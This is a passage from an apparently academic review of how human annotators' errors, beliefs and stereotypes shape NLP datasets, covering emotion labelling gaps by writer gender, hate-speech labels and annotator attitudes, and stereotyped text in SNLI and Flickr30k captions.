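Majority voting reduced the errors for both groups but did not narrow the gap, as one would expect if annotators tend to make the same mistakes on the same texts. The first P-value exaggerates the strength of the evidence because it was calculated as if the five labels for each text were independent, although an unclear description may mislead all five annotators. The second P-value avoids this problem and falls just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The gap after voting amounts to about 22 of the 423 texts by men, so it needs confirmation in another collection. The German companion to enISEAR, which Troiano and colleagues built in the same way, would be an obvious choice.

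### A false difference between groups

Unequal error rates can create a difference between groups that feel exactly the same. Suppose an equal share of women and men express an emotion, and annotators miss it more often in men. The measured rate will then be higher for women by

false difference = (1 − women's error rate) / (1 − men's error rate) − 1

Smirnov and colleagues calculated this for their classifiers. As an illustration with human annotators, if 1,000 women and 1,000 men all wrote about being sad, annotators with the error rates from enISEAR (23.6% for women and 27.8% for men) would label 764 women and 722 men as sad. That is about 5.8% more women than men, calculated as (1 − 0.236) / (1 − 0.278) − 1. With the error rates after majority voting, the difference is 6.8%.

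This is only a rough guide to what would happen in a real project, because the error rates are averages over seven emotions and the formula includes missed cases but not false ones. When annotators read shame as guilt, for example, they lower the count for shame and raise it for guilt.

The formula also compares an all-women group with an all-men group. With the same human error rates, a group that is 70% women would differ from one that is 50% women by only about 1.1%.

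The false difference between men and women exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of classifier and mood tag, and reached 50%. Averaged over classifiers, it ranged from 3.8% for "annoyed" to 23.7% for "excited". Smirnov and colleagues compare these figures with changes that earlier research had measured on social media, such as a 20% rise in anxiety after the election of a Spanish prime minister. The comparison is worrying for studies that compare men with women, but less so for studies of one platform over time, because the platform's users would have to change from nearly all women to nearly all men, or the reverse, to produce the full effect.

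### Stereotyped reading and guesses about gender

Annotators who didn't know a writer's gender could still have guessed it and then read the text accordingly. Most readers of the sentence about the rude daughter will picture a man, because the writer has a wife. Two studies tested how well people guess a writer's gender.

Sikdar, Sachdeva and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews*, gave three volunteers 300 Amazon reviews without the user names and asked whether each reviewer was definitely or probably male or female. Checked against the user names, the majority answer was right for 204 reviews and wrong for 41, and the other 55 had no majority. Volunteers took 22% of the men for women but only 7% of the women for men. The majority answer was "definitely" for only 53 reviews, and 52 of those were correct.

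Sikdar and colleagues conclude that people are not very good at this task. But when a majority of the volunteers agreed, they were right 83% of the time, far better than chance. The reviews may have been easy, though, since the researchers' own model had classified all of them correctly.

The larger study is Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*. For each of 2,607 Twitter users, nine annotators read 20 tweets and guessed whether the user was male or female. Individual guesses were right 75.7% of the time and majority votes 85.8%.

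The annotators relied on associations that were mostly true, such as men tweeting more about sport, but gave them too much weight. They also overestimated how strongly joy indicated that a user was a woman, and how strongly anger and fear indicated a man. The exaggeration was slight for joy, which had a correlation of 0.245 with being female and 0.255 with being perceived as female.

Flekova and colleagues then trained two classifiers on the same tweets, one with the users' real genders as labels and the other with the annotators' majority guesses. On new users, the classifier trained on real genders correctly identified about 86% of the men, and the one trained on guesses identified 79%. This is direct evidence that a model can learn a systematic error from annotators, something Smirnov and colleagues could only suspect for emotion.

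Flekova and colleagues' results do not show that guesses about gender caused the errors in enISEAR. The enISEAR descriptions average about 25 words, which gives readers much less to go on than 20 tweets. Flekova and colleagues also studied how people infer gender from emotion, whereas a stereotype in emotion labelling would lead annotators to infer emotion from gender. An annotator who believes that men get angry and women get sad would tend to mislabel men's sadness as anger and women's anger as sadness. Smirnov and colleagues report how often annotators were wrong for each gender but not which wrong labels they chose, so their figures do not show whether this pattern occurred.

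### Less explicit writing and different events

The gap could also come from the texts. In *Sexual Dimorphism in Language, and the Gender Shift Hypothesis of Homosexuality*, women used more positive and more negative emotion words than men, while men used more words related to anger. This fits the TalkLife results fairly well, as "annoyed", "frustrated" and "angry" had the smallest false differences, although "furious" had the second largest.

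The dictionary methods are the best evidence for this explanation. They give the same words the same score whoever wrote them, yet they too made more errors on men's posts. Differences in the texts, or in how men and women tag them, must therefore be enough to produce a gap in the software's errors, and could also produce one in human readers' errors.

The differences in writing need not be large, because the gap in enISEAR is also small. Park, Yaden and colleagues (2016), in *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men*, analysed 10 million Facebook messages and found that most language differed little by gender.

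The writers' labels may also be partly at fault. If men find it harder to name their feelings, more of them may choose a tag that doesn't fit, and a reader who understood the post correctly would be marked wrong. This is less of a problem in enISEAR, where the researchers chose the emotion, although a writer could still describe an event that fits it badly.

Men and women may also have written about different things. The mix of emotions cannot explain the gap in enISEAR, because it was almost the same for both. Shame, the hardest emotion to recognise, accounts for 57 of the 423 texts by men and 86 of the 578 by women. If annotators had made errors at the average rate for each emotion regardless of the writer's gender, they would have mislabelled 24.9% of men's texts and 25.7% of women's. Their actual error rate was higher for men's texts than for women's.

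Differences in the events men and women describe are harder to rule out as an explanation. On Facebook, Park and colleagues found that women's most typical topics included friends and family, while men's included swearing, anger and objects. According to *Emotions under Discussion*, a study of Wikipedia editors, women expressed more positive emotion than men, but this difference might disappear once the topics they work on are taken into account. If men more often describe events that could cause several different emotions, annotators will make more errors on men's texts even if they read men's and women's accounts of similar events equally accurately.

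Differences in the texts are the likelier explanation for the gap on present evidence, but stereotyped reading is also possible and hasn't been tested. A cue-change experiment could distinguish the two, for example by changing "my wife" to "my husband" in the same description. Smirnov and colleagues suggest that the gap they found is a lower bound because nobody told the annotators the writers' gender. This is a guess, since knowing the gender could also help annotators interpret a reserved text. Masking the writer's identity is not a complete remedy, because the gap appeared with the identity already hidden.

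### Matching annotators to writers

If annotators misread people unlike themselves, a project could assign each text to annotators who resemble its writer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested this with 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States. The writers marked every emotion they believed each of their posts expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Three annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race also labelled each post, as did three who differed from the writer on at least two of these traits. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the posts too.

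In the results below, precision is the share of emotions marked by annotators that the author also marked, and recall is the share of emotions marked by the author that annotators also marked. All scores are averages over the emotions.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched annotators | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Unmatched annotators | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

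Matching raised F1 slightly, by 0.04 on this measure and by 0.02 when Li and colleagues compared individual annotators (0.30 against 0.28, a statistically significant difference). After they merged the emotions into seven broad groups, matched annotators scored 0.47 and unmatched ones 0.45. These averages are a better guide to the size of the benefit than the medians. The majority vote's median F1 across posts was 0.29 for matched annotators and 0 for unmatched ones, but a median can drop to zero when slightly more than half of the posts have no correct label.

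Li and colleagues matched annotators to writers on all three traits at once and had too few people in each subgroup to separate the traits' effects. So their results don't show whether men read men's emotions better, or whether matching would reduce the gap in enISEAR. Matching also requires collecting personal information about writers and finding enough annotators of each kind. The researchers could not recruit enough Asian participants aged 44 to 59 for this study.

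The language models' advantage came from recall. They tended to mark more emotions than the writers had, so they caught more of the correct ones, but their precision was no better than that of matched annotators. The models' labels also matched one another more often than the human annotators' labels did, yet the models still missed half of the emotions the writers reported. When Li and colleagues gave the models the writer's age, gender and race, F1 changed by a statistically significant amount, but the median stayed at 0.40.

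Annotators cannot eliminate all of the remaining mismatch. One writer introduced a pet dove with a smiley and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, but nothing in the words suggests optimism. Other writers chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional language. Two of the researchers, with a third settling disagreements, judged that the post's content could not reasonably justify the writer's label in 9.2% of cases. They kept those labels in the analysis because an outsider who finds a self-report implausible may be wrong.

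## Studies linking annotators' beliefs and group membership to their labels

If stereotypes shape labels, annotators who hold a stereotype should label differently from those who don't. Researchers can test this by asking annotators about their beliefs and comparing the answers with their labels. Many datasets record only an annotator's gender, age or race, so other researchers compare those groups instead and have to guess at the beliefs behind any difference. Researchers can't assign beliefs or group memberships at random, so other differences between the annotators may explain what they find.

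### Beliefs about groups and hate-speech labels

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) used a theory from social psychology that stereotypes of groups vary mainly in warmth (whether the group seems friendly and trustworthy) and competence (whether it seems capable). They recruited 1,228 American adults and kept the 857 who passed quality checks. Participants used 8-point scales to rate a typical member of each of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals. The warmth score combined ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness, and the competence score was a rating of intelligence. Participants then read 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, and decided which were hate speech.

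Warmth ratings made no significant difference. Each extra point in a group's competence rating was associated with 3% more hate labels on posts about that group, or about 23% more from the bottom to the top of the scale. An annotator who would label three of the seven posts as hate at the lowest rating would label 3.7 at the highest. Davani and colleagues suggest that people are quicker to protect groups they respect and tend to ignore attacks on others.

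Even this modest effect may be larger than it would be in ordinary projects, because the researchers chose posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, lists the posts. In one, the writer complains that everything on Instagram is in Portuguese now and ends with "Build that Wall!" Reasonable people can disagree about whether that is hate speech, so annotators' beliefs can easily affect how they label it.

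The statistical models included warmth and competence but not politics. A conservative who rates liberals as unintelligent and sees little harm in an insult to them may do both out of the same dislike. The association is evidence that annotators' labels are related to their attitudes to a group, but not that their beliefs about the group's competence changed the labels.

Davani and colleagues also report that each extra point of competence went with 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other annotators. This result is harder to trust because the formula they print for disagreement counts the annotators who gave the *same* label. That may just be a slip in the text, but if the calculation followed the formula, the finding is reversed.

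### Trained annotators and classifier errors

The researchers next analysed the full collection of 27,665 Gab posts, which 18 trained research assistants had labelled. The researchers did not know these annotators' beliefs, so they estimated the stereotypes common in society from word embeddings based on Wikipedia. Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers based on which words occur together. A group's competence score was the average similarity between its name and 192 competence-related words. The researchers calculated warmth in the same way.

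Posts about groups with low competence scores received more hate labels, the opposite of the untrained participants' labelling. Davani and colleagues suggest that training may have made the research assistants, who were mostly young, educated and liberal, more alert to attacks on marginalised groups. Alternatively, Gab's users may attack those groups more often. In that case, this pattern would appear even if every label were correct, so the result is not evidence of stereotyping by annotators.

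The research assistants also disagreed more about posts on groups with low scores for warmth or competence. For competence, this may have the same cause, because annotators easily agree about a group that hardly anyone attacks. Agreement was low overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 in the 2021 version, or 0.67 on a variant that adjusts for the rarity of hate labels.

The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on these labels, 100 times each, using a random 80% of the posts for training and the rest for testing. All three wrongly flagged posts as hate speech more often when the posts mentioned groups with low warmth or competence scores. The hate speech that the classifiers missed showed no consistent pattern.

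Davani and colleagues conclude that annotators' stereotypes contribute to these errors, but their design cannot show this. They counted a classifier's flag as wrong when most annotators had labelled the post "not hate". If a stereotype had led most annotators to label a post as hate and the classifier had reproduced that label, they would have counted it as correct. A more likely explanation is that certain groups' names appeared in many of the hateful posts used to train the classifiers, which then treated the names themselves as signs of hate.

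### Racist beliefs and two kinds of post

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found a much stronger link between beliefs and labels. They had 641 crowdworkers in the United States rate 15 posts on how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE), and five contained swearwords. The workers then answered questions about their beliefs, including an established scale of racist beliefs that covers denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities. The correlations with ratings of racism were:

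| Annotator's beliefs | Anti-Black posts | AAE posts |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.53 | not significant |
| Offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.47 | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | not significant |

Squaring the correlations shows that racist beliefs are associated with 33% of the variation in ratings of anti-Black posts and less than 1% of the variation in ratings of AAE posts. In their abstract, Sap and colleagues present the two findings side by side, as if they were equally strong. They found no significant association between any belief and ratings of how offensive the AAE posts were.

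The strong correlation comes partly from an overlap between the two measures. One of the anti-Black posts contains the claim that racism against Black people isn't a big deal. An annotator who denies that racial inequality exists is likely to agree, and so is unlikely to call the post racist. The result shows that people's opinions about racism affect what they label as racist, which matters a great deal for hate speech datasets, but it doesn't show that annotators make unsupported assumptions about a writer. The AAE posts are a better test of that because their content was harmless, and the association almost disappears for them.

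In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts. Each post had six annotators, and one question measured each belief. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, while racist beliefs had no significant association with either rating. Unlike in the first study, the AAE posts could contain swearwords and slurs. Conservatives had rated swearing as more offensive in the first study, so part of the difference may come from the swearing rather than the dialect. They were especially likely to rate posts as racist if the posts contained a slur that many African Americans have reclaimed. Some may have judged the writers unfairly, while others may think the word is racist whoever uses it.

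Sap and colleagues also compared the annotators' ratings with scores from the toxicity detector Perspective. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with ratings by annotators high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with ratings by annotators low in those beliefs (0.17). The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and the researchers describe the analysis as a pilot.

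### Group membership and hate speech

Studies that record only demographics can be much larger. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, used a dataset in which 8,472 crowdworkers gave 135,556 labels to 39,565 posts. The dataset also records which groups each post was about. The researchers first tested whether annotators see more hate in posts aimed at their own group than other annotators see in the same posts. They measured the direction of the difference as

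intensity = (labels more hateful − labels less hateful) / (labels more hateful + labels less hateful)

where "more hateful" means that annotators in the group chose a more hateful label than the others did. Labels that match don't count. An intensity of 1 means that every difference was in the direction of more hate, and 0 means that the differences balanced out.

Annotators judged hate against their own group significantly differently from other annotators for 16 of 29 characteristics, at a lenient threshold of 0.1 after correction for the number of tests. They saw more hate in ten cases and less in six. Most differences had an intensity between −0.25 and 0.25, where 0.25 means that the group gave the more hateful label in 62.5% of the cases where labels differed. Transgender annotators judging posts about transgender people were among the few groups whose labels differed both strongly and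 often.

When the researchers compared every kind of annotator with every kind of target, the results were significant for 900 of the 1,950 combinations. Younger annotators tended to see less hate than older ones, perhaps because they are more used to the language of social media. Men generally saw less hate than other annotators but saw more when the targets were gay people.

These counts probably overstate how many groups differ. The significance test compares labels rather than people, and each annotator gave about 17 labels, so a few unusually strict people in a small group can produce a significant result. The comparisons also look at one characteristic at a time, so a difference between religious groups, for example, could be due to age.

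Giorgi and colleagues then tested whether language models could reproduce these differences. They gave the model Solar each annotator's demographic profile and had it relabel the same posts. Only 65 of the 1,950 combinations showed a significant difference, compared with 900 for people. In the 36 combinations where both people and the model showed a significant difference, the intensities of those differences were practically unrelated (a correlation of −0.11), and three other models did no better. All four were small open models from 2023 and 2024, far weaker than current ones. The result is still a reason not to assume that a demographic profile in a prompt will reproduce the judgements of the people it describes.

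### Age, race and education in a representative sample

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presents POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people whose sex, age and race matched the US population. In one of its four tasks, 262 annotators rated Reddit comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5. Black annotators rated the same comment 0.29 points higher than White annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

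In another task, which tested reading comprehension, 459 annotators marked the answer to a question in a passage. Measured against the correct answers, annotators with a graduate degree had an F1 score 0.06 higher than those with a high-school education. Scores also differed by race and age. Pei and Jurgens connect the racial gaps to unequal education and economic opportunity. Whatever their cause, these differences in reading comprehension are not evidence of stereotyping.

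The statistics have a weakness here too. The analysis allows for differences in how offensive the comments are, but not for differences in how strict the annotators are. Each annotator rated 50 comments, and 50 ratings from one person provide much less information about a group than one rating from each of 50 people. Suppose stable differences between annotators make up a fifth of the variation that remains after allowing for the comments. The uncertainty about each group would then be √(1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 3.3, times as large as Pei and Jurgens report, and none of their group differences in offensiveness would be significant. The one-fifth is only an assumption, but it shows that ignoring differences between annotators could change the conclusions.

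Pei and Jurgens also found that White annotators' average ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the comments' original scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. They infer that most of the original annotators were probably White. But each comment received fewer than nine ratings on average, presumably most from White annotators and perhaps one from a Black annotator. An average of six ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so it will correlate better with almost any other set of scores.

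### Gender differences on other tasks

In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues measured the difference between men's and women's labels, then shuffled the genders among the annotators up to 10,000 times and counted how often a random split produced a larger difference. Shuffling by annotator rather than by label keeps each person's labels together, so the effect of a few extreme annotators can't easily be mistaken for a gender difference.

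The researchers applied the method to four datasets, covering emotion in headlines, similarity between words, sentiment, and natural language inference. Only the sentiment dataset showed a significant difference between men and women (p = 0.02). Among about 1,480 annotators, men more often chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative", while women more often chose "neutral" or the extremes. This is a difference in how they used the scale, and doesn't mean that either gender read the texts more favourably. The p-value also overstates the strength of the evidence, because the researchers tested the difference after seeing it in their charts.

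Biester and colleagues also tested whether annotators agree more with people of their own gender, and found no significant evidence of this in any dataset.

The null results for headlines are weak evidence because only three men and three women rated them. Six people can be divided into two groups of three in just ten ways, so the test could hardly have detected a difference. The results for sentiment and inference are more informative because they involve hundreds of annotators. Biester and colleagues point out that earlier studies which did find differences often dealt with racism or hate speech, where the annotators may belong to the group under attack. This fits Sap and colleagues' finding that women rated anti-Black posts about a third of a standard deviation more offensive than men did.

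*P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, 2026) found small differences between groups of annotators on a highly subjective task that is not mainly about hate. Its 543 annotators, from the United States and the United Kingdom, marked which of ten social dimensions, such as support, romance or conflict, they saw in comments from Instagram, Reddit and YouTube. Men chose slightly more labels per comment than women (1.83 against 1.70) and favoured somewhat different ones. But the platform a comment came from affected the labels more than any characteristic of the annotators did.

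### Political distance and vague statements

Annotators of political texts often know a party's reputation and have feelings about it, which could bias their labels. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, using a preregistered experiment in the Netherlands and a close replication in the United States, each with about 2,000 participants. Participants read short statements by parties and answered whether the party supported something, opposed it, or took no stance.

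The researchers randomly varied whether the statement named the party or called it "X", and whether it was explicit or vague. An explicit American statement was that Republicans say immigration "should be made more difficult". The vague version was that they say many immigrants are crossing the border. The researchers also calculated how far each participant was from the party on a left–right scale.

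On average, this distance had almost no effect on whether participants identified the party's position correctly. For vague statements, the effects were small and inconsistent. Dutch participants far from a party were slightly more accurate than its sympathisers under a strict definition, by which a vague statement never expresses a stance. Americans far from a party were slightly less accurate under a more lenient definition, which accepts some inferences from context. Political knowledge had no consistent effect either. The abstract's warning that ideology and knowledge can interfere with annotators' judgement gives a stronger impression than these results justify.

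The wording of the statements affected participants' answers far more than their politics did. Almost everyone understood the explicit statements, but about 85% read a stance into the vague ones when the party was named, and 80% still did when it was hidden. In a separate exploratory analysis, vagueness lowered the rate of correct answers by 45 percentage points with the party named and by 30 with it hidden. Naming the party therefore encouraged some assumptions, but most participants made them without it. Whether these assumptions count as errors depends on the annotation guidelines, since a project studying how voters understand politicians may want to capture them.

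### Inferring stereotypes from group differences

Van der Velden and colleagues found that people across the political spectrum read positions into statements that didn't express any. Comparisons between political groups miss this kind of assumption because the groups share it.

Many annotators, whatever their race, may likewise misjudge posts in African American English (AAE). In Sap and colleagues' first study, Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE posts. Yet in the 2019 experiment, information about the dialect made annotators less likely to call AAE tweets offensive.

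When groups do label differently, stereotypes are only one possible reason. The studies above suggest others, including familiarity with online language, habits in using rating scales, education, and having been a target of abuse. Measuring annotators' beliefs narrows the possibilities but does not by itself show that a belief caused an error.

### Group averages and individual annotators

Even a reliable group difference is a weak predictor of any one person's ratings. In Sap and colleagues' first study, Black annotators rated anti-Black posts 0.30 standard deviations more offensive than white annotators did. If both groups' ratings follow a bell curve of the same width, a randomly chosen Black annotator will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. These ratings are averages over five posts, so predictions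 for a single post would be even less certain.

The *P1SCO* data point the same way. If people from the same group saw texts in the same way, they should agree with one another more than with everyone else. Averaged over all labels and platforms, Krippendorff's alpha was:

| Annotators | Average alpha |
|---|---|
| All | 0.15 |
| Women | 0.16 |
| Men | 0.14 |
| United Kingdom | 0.17 |
| United States | 0.14 |

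Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that demographic groups agree more among themselves than annotators do overall, but in these figures women and British annotators agree only very slightly more than the whole pool, and men and Americans agree slightly less. The researchers base their main analysis on Cohen's kappa, which gives far higher values. For the label "other" on YouTube comments, they report a kappa of 0.97 and an alpha of 0.02. Annotators hardly ever used that label, so the high kappa probably reflects how often they all left it out.

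### What a more varied pool can change

In the 2021 version of their paper, Davani and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators with more varied social and ideological backgrounds to reduce bias in classifiers. They did not test this, and none of the other studies here compared labels from a narrow pool with labels from a varied one. But the group differences in these studies give a rough idea of what to expect from a more varied pool.

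Changing the mix of annotators would usually have a small effect on average labels. In Pei and Jurgens' data, Black annotators' offensiveness ratings were 0.29 points higher than White annotators'. If a project replaced White annotators with Black ones until the Black share rose from 13% to 50%, the average rating would rise by 0.37 × 0.29, or about 0.11 points on a five-point scale. The effect could be much larger for comments about a particular group if annotators from that group understand something that others miss, although a majority vote could then discard their contribution.

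Variety among annotators makes differences in how groups label visible, provided that the project records who gave which label, which few projects do. When Biester and colleagues asked the researchers behind 23 papers about their annotators' demographics, 16 replied, and most of those had not collected any demographic data. Variety would not make groups label more alike, and it would probably not increase agreement and might lower it.

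Whether the labels become less stereotyped depends on who joins the annotator pool. Annotators' beliefs predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts much better than their race or gender did, so a pool that is diverse in race and gender may still have little variety in beliefs. But recruiting for variety in beliefs will also bring in more people who see nothing racist in anti-Black posts. The labels will then represent the public better, but fewer racist posts may be labelled as racist.

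Van der Velden and colleagues suggest choosing between these aims based on what the labels are for. A study of how audiences react to political messages needs annotators who resemble the audience, while a study of what the writers meant may do better with precise definitions and thorough training. For texts in AAE, Sap and colleagues recommend including annotators who speak the dialect or understand that its typical words are not inherently toxic. Researchers could test annotators for that knowledge directly instead of inferring it from their race.

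## Stereotypes in text that annotators write themselves

For some datasets, annotators write text themselves instead of only labelling what others have written. Researchers may show them a photo and ask for a caption, or give them a label and ask for a sentence that fits it. An annotator's assumption then becomes part of the wording, so correcting the label won't remove it.

A well-known example is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs of sentences. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how it was built. About 2,500 crowdworkers saw photo captions without the photos. For each caption, they used the caption and "what you know about the world" to write one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The instructions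 gave three examples for a caption about two dogs running through a field: there are animals outdoors (true), some puppies are running to catch a stick (might be true), and the pets are sitting on a couch (false).

To write something that might be true, workers have to invent a detail. In a sample pair from SNLI's Hugging Face dataset page, a worker calls two embracing women sisters.

The captions used in SNLI came from an earlier dataset, Flickr30k, for which crowdworkers had described about 30,000 photos. Assumptions could therefore enter SNLI twice, when someone described a photo and when someone else wrote about that description.

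### Guesses about people in photos

Flickr30k's makers wanted captions that describe only what a photo shows. Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, browsed the collection and found many captions that add details the photo doesn't show. One photo shows a blond young woman and a bald man with his arms crossed, looking at each other. Only one of its five captions describes just what is visible. Another is "A worker is being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture." The other three describe a manager talking to an employee about job performance, a boss criticising the woman, and employees talking about work.

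Van Miltenburg sorts such guesses into six kinds: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relationship, and status or occupation. Writers often describe older people near children as parents, small children as siblings, and a man and a woman as lovers. One writer assumed that a man in a workshop was a graphic designer.

Van Miltenburg reads the boss captions as reflecting the stereotype that men manage and women obey. The photo is only weak evidence for this. Two of the five captions explicitly describe the man as the boss, and his crossed arms may have prompted them as much as his gender did. Captions for a similar photo with the roles reversed would help to separate the two explanations. Van Miltenburg found his examples by browsing and gives no estimate of how common such guesses are.

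He did count one pattern, which was how often writers mentioned a baby's ethnicity or skin colour. Among the photos with "baby" in a caption, they did so for 5 of the 504 photos of white babies (1%), 3 of the 66 of Asian babies (5%) and 4 of the 36 of Black babies (11%). The numbers are small, but they suggest that writers treated white as the default. The captions may all be accurate, since the bias lies in which babies' ethnicity writers mention.

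In *Run Like a Girl!*, Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda (2023) found a similar imbalance in ManyNames, a dataset in which about 30 crowdworkers named the highlighted person or object in each photo. When the person was playing a sport, workers could write something like "surfer" or just "woman". On average, 46% of the names for men and boys mentioned the sport, compared with 35% for women and girls. A model trained on the names reproduced the gap.

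With more than 1,700 photos, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the analysis did not account for the sport in each photo. Several of the sport-related names, such as "batter" and "pitcher", come from baseball. If the baseball photos mostly show men, part of the gap may reflect the sport rather than the player's gender.

### Word associations in SNLI

Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, looked for words that SNLI's workers wrote unusually often when a caption mentioned a particular group. Their measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI):

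PMI = log [ P(caption word and written word together) / (P(caption word) × P(written word)) ]

The top of the fraction is how often the two words occur together, and the bottom is how often they would do so if they were unrelated. Suppose that in 100,000 sentence pairs, 5,000 captions contain "women" and 40 of the workers' sentences contain "gossip". If the words were unrelated, they would occur together in about 5,000 × 40 / 100,000 = 2 pairs. If they actually do so in 20, PMI is log(20 / 2), or about 2.3 with natural logarithms. A PMI of 0 means no association. (Rudinger and colleagues counted pairs of words rather than pairs of sentences, but the principle is the same.)

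PMI favours rare words. In the same example, a word that appears only five times, always with "women", scores log(5 / 0.25), or about 3.0, which is higher than "gossip". This is probably why the misspelling "wemon" is among the top five words for "women" in SNLI. The researchers excluded combinations that occurred fewer than five times and tested the rest for significance. The words below are a selection from their top ten for each kind of sentence, and all of them passed the test:

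| Word in caption | Sentence is true | Sentence might be true | Sentence is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | scarves, smile | gossip, husbands, actresses | bikinis, dresses, men |
| Men | workers, computers, cowboys | engineers, thieves, reminisce | motel |
| Girls | cheerleaders, dance | gymnasts, bikinis, selfies | dolls, boys |
| Boys | fighting, play | league, recess, trunks | beds, homework, girls |

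Rudinger and colleagues found the clearest stereotypes for gender, especially in sentences that annotators wrote to be possibly true. They judged this from lists of associated words and did not test it. Associations with race were weaker, but the words linked to "Asian man" included "rice", "shrimp" and "cooks". For age, "old woman" was linked to "knits" and "grandmother".

Some of the associations have other explanations. The researchers cite "men" as a sign that workers define women in relation to men, but the word appears on the list for "women" only for false sentences. Workers probably replaced "women" with "men" to make the caption false, a tactic the researchers describe for race.

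Other associations may come from the photos, because the measure counts a word in an annotator's sentence even if the caption already contained it. For example, the top word for "old man" is "ferret". Each photo has five captions and each caption led to three sentences, so a single photo of an old man with a ferret could supply 15 pairs.

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, repeated the analysis on part of SNLI and left out words already in the caption. In sentences that might be true, "men" was still associated with "businessmen", "workers" and "construction", and "woman" with "husband". So workers added gendered words of their own. Some may have had good reason, for example if a caption mentioned men in hard hats. Neither study ran the stronger test of giving workers the same caption with only the gender changed.

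Individual sentences are clearer evidence of stereotyping. One worker, asked for a sentence that might be true given a caption about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, wrote that the Muslims are terrorists. Another, asked for a false sentence about an African American man looking at butchered meat, wrote that a black man is in jail. Both labels are correct by the rules of the task, so checking them would not reveal the stereotypes. Rudinger and colleagues do not estimate how common such sentences are.

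### Personal writing habits

Annotators also leave traces in their text that are unrelated to social groups. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied these traces in three datasets: MNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied sources, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Between 84 and 380 people wrote each dataset, and a few of them wrote much of it.

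The researchers first trained a language model, BERT, with and without a code identifying who had written each example. They then tested the model on examples by writers who were absent from the training data, using five groups of five writers per dataset, and compared its accuracy with that on a random test set of the same size:

| | Accuracy without writer's identity | Accuracy with writer's identity | Change in accuracy with new writers |
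|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

Knowing who wrote the text helped in all three datasets, although the gain for CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Only OpenBookQA showed a drop for every group of new writers.

A drop in accuracy might mean that the new writers wrote harder examples. Geva and colleagues tested this by holding out all the examples by one prolific writer, then moving 10% to 30% of them into the training data. If the examples were only harder, training on a few of them should hardly help. In the two question datasets, accuracy on that writer's questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points. In MNLI it barely changed, so the differences between writers there mostly reflected difficulty.

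These results are good evidence that models can learn individual writers' habits. For example, if one writer tends to make the correct answer the longest, a model that recognises the writer can choose the longest answer without understanding the question. Geva and colleagues did not measure stereotyping, so the results are not evidence of it. One writer's stereotype could produce the same effect, but a stereotype shared by all the writers could not, because knowing who wrote an example would not help the model, and it would do just as well on new writers who held the same belief.

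Annotators also share many habits that have nothing to do with stereotypes. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), the phrase "nobody is" occurs only in false sentences, probably because denying the caption is an easy way to contradict it.

### Patterns copied from the instructions

Shared habits can also come from the instructions annotators receive. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared the examples in the instructions for 14 datasets, mostly for question answering, with what crowdworkers then wrote. The most common word pattern in each dataset's examples, such as questions that begin "How long", appeared on average in about 73% of the examples and 61% of the collected items. In Quoref, a dataset of questions that require tracking people and things through a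 passage, questions asking for someone's name made up 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of what workers wrote.

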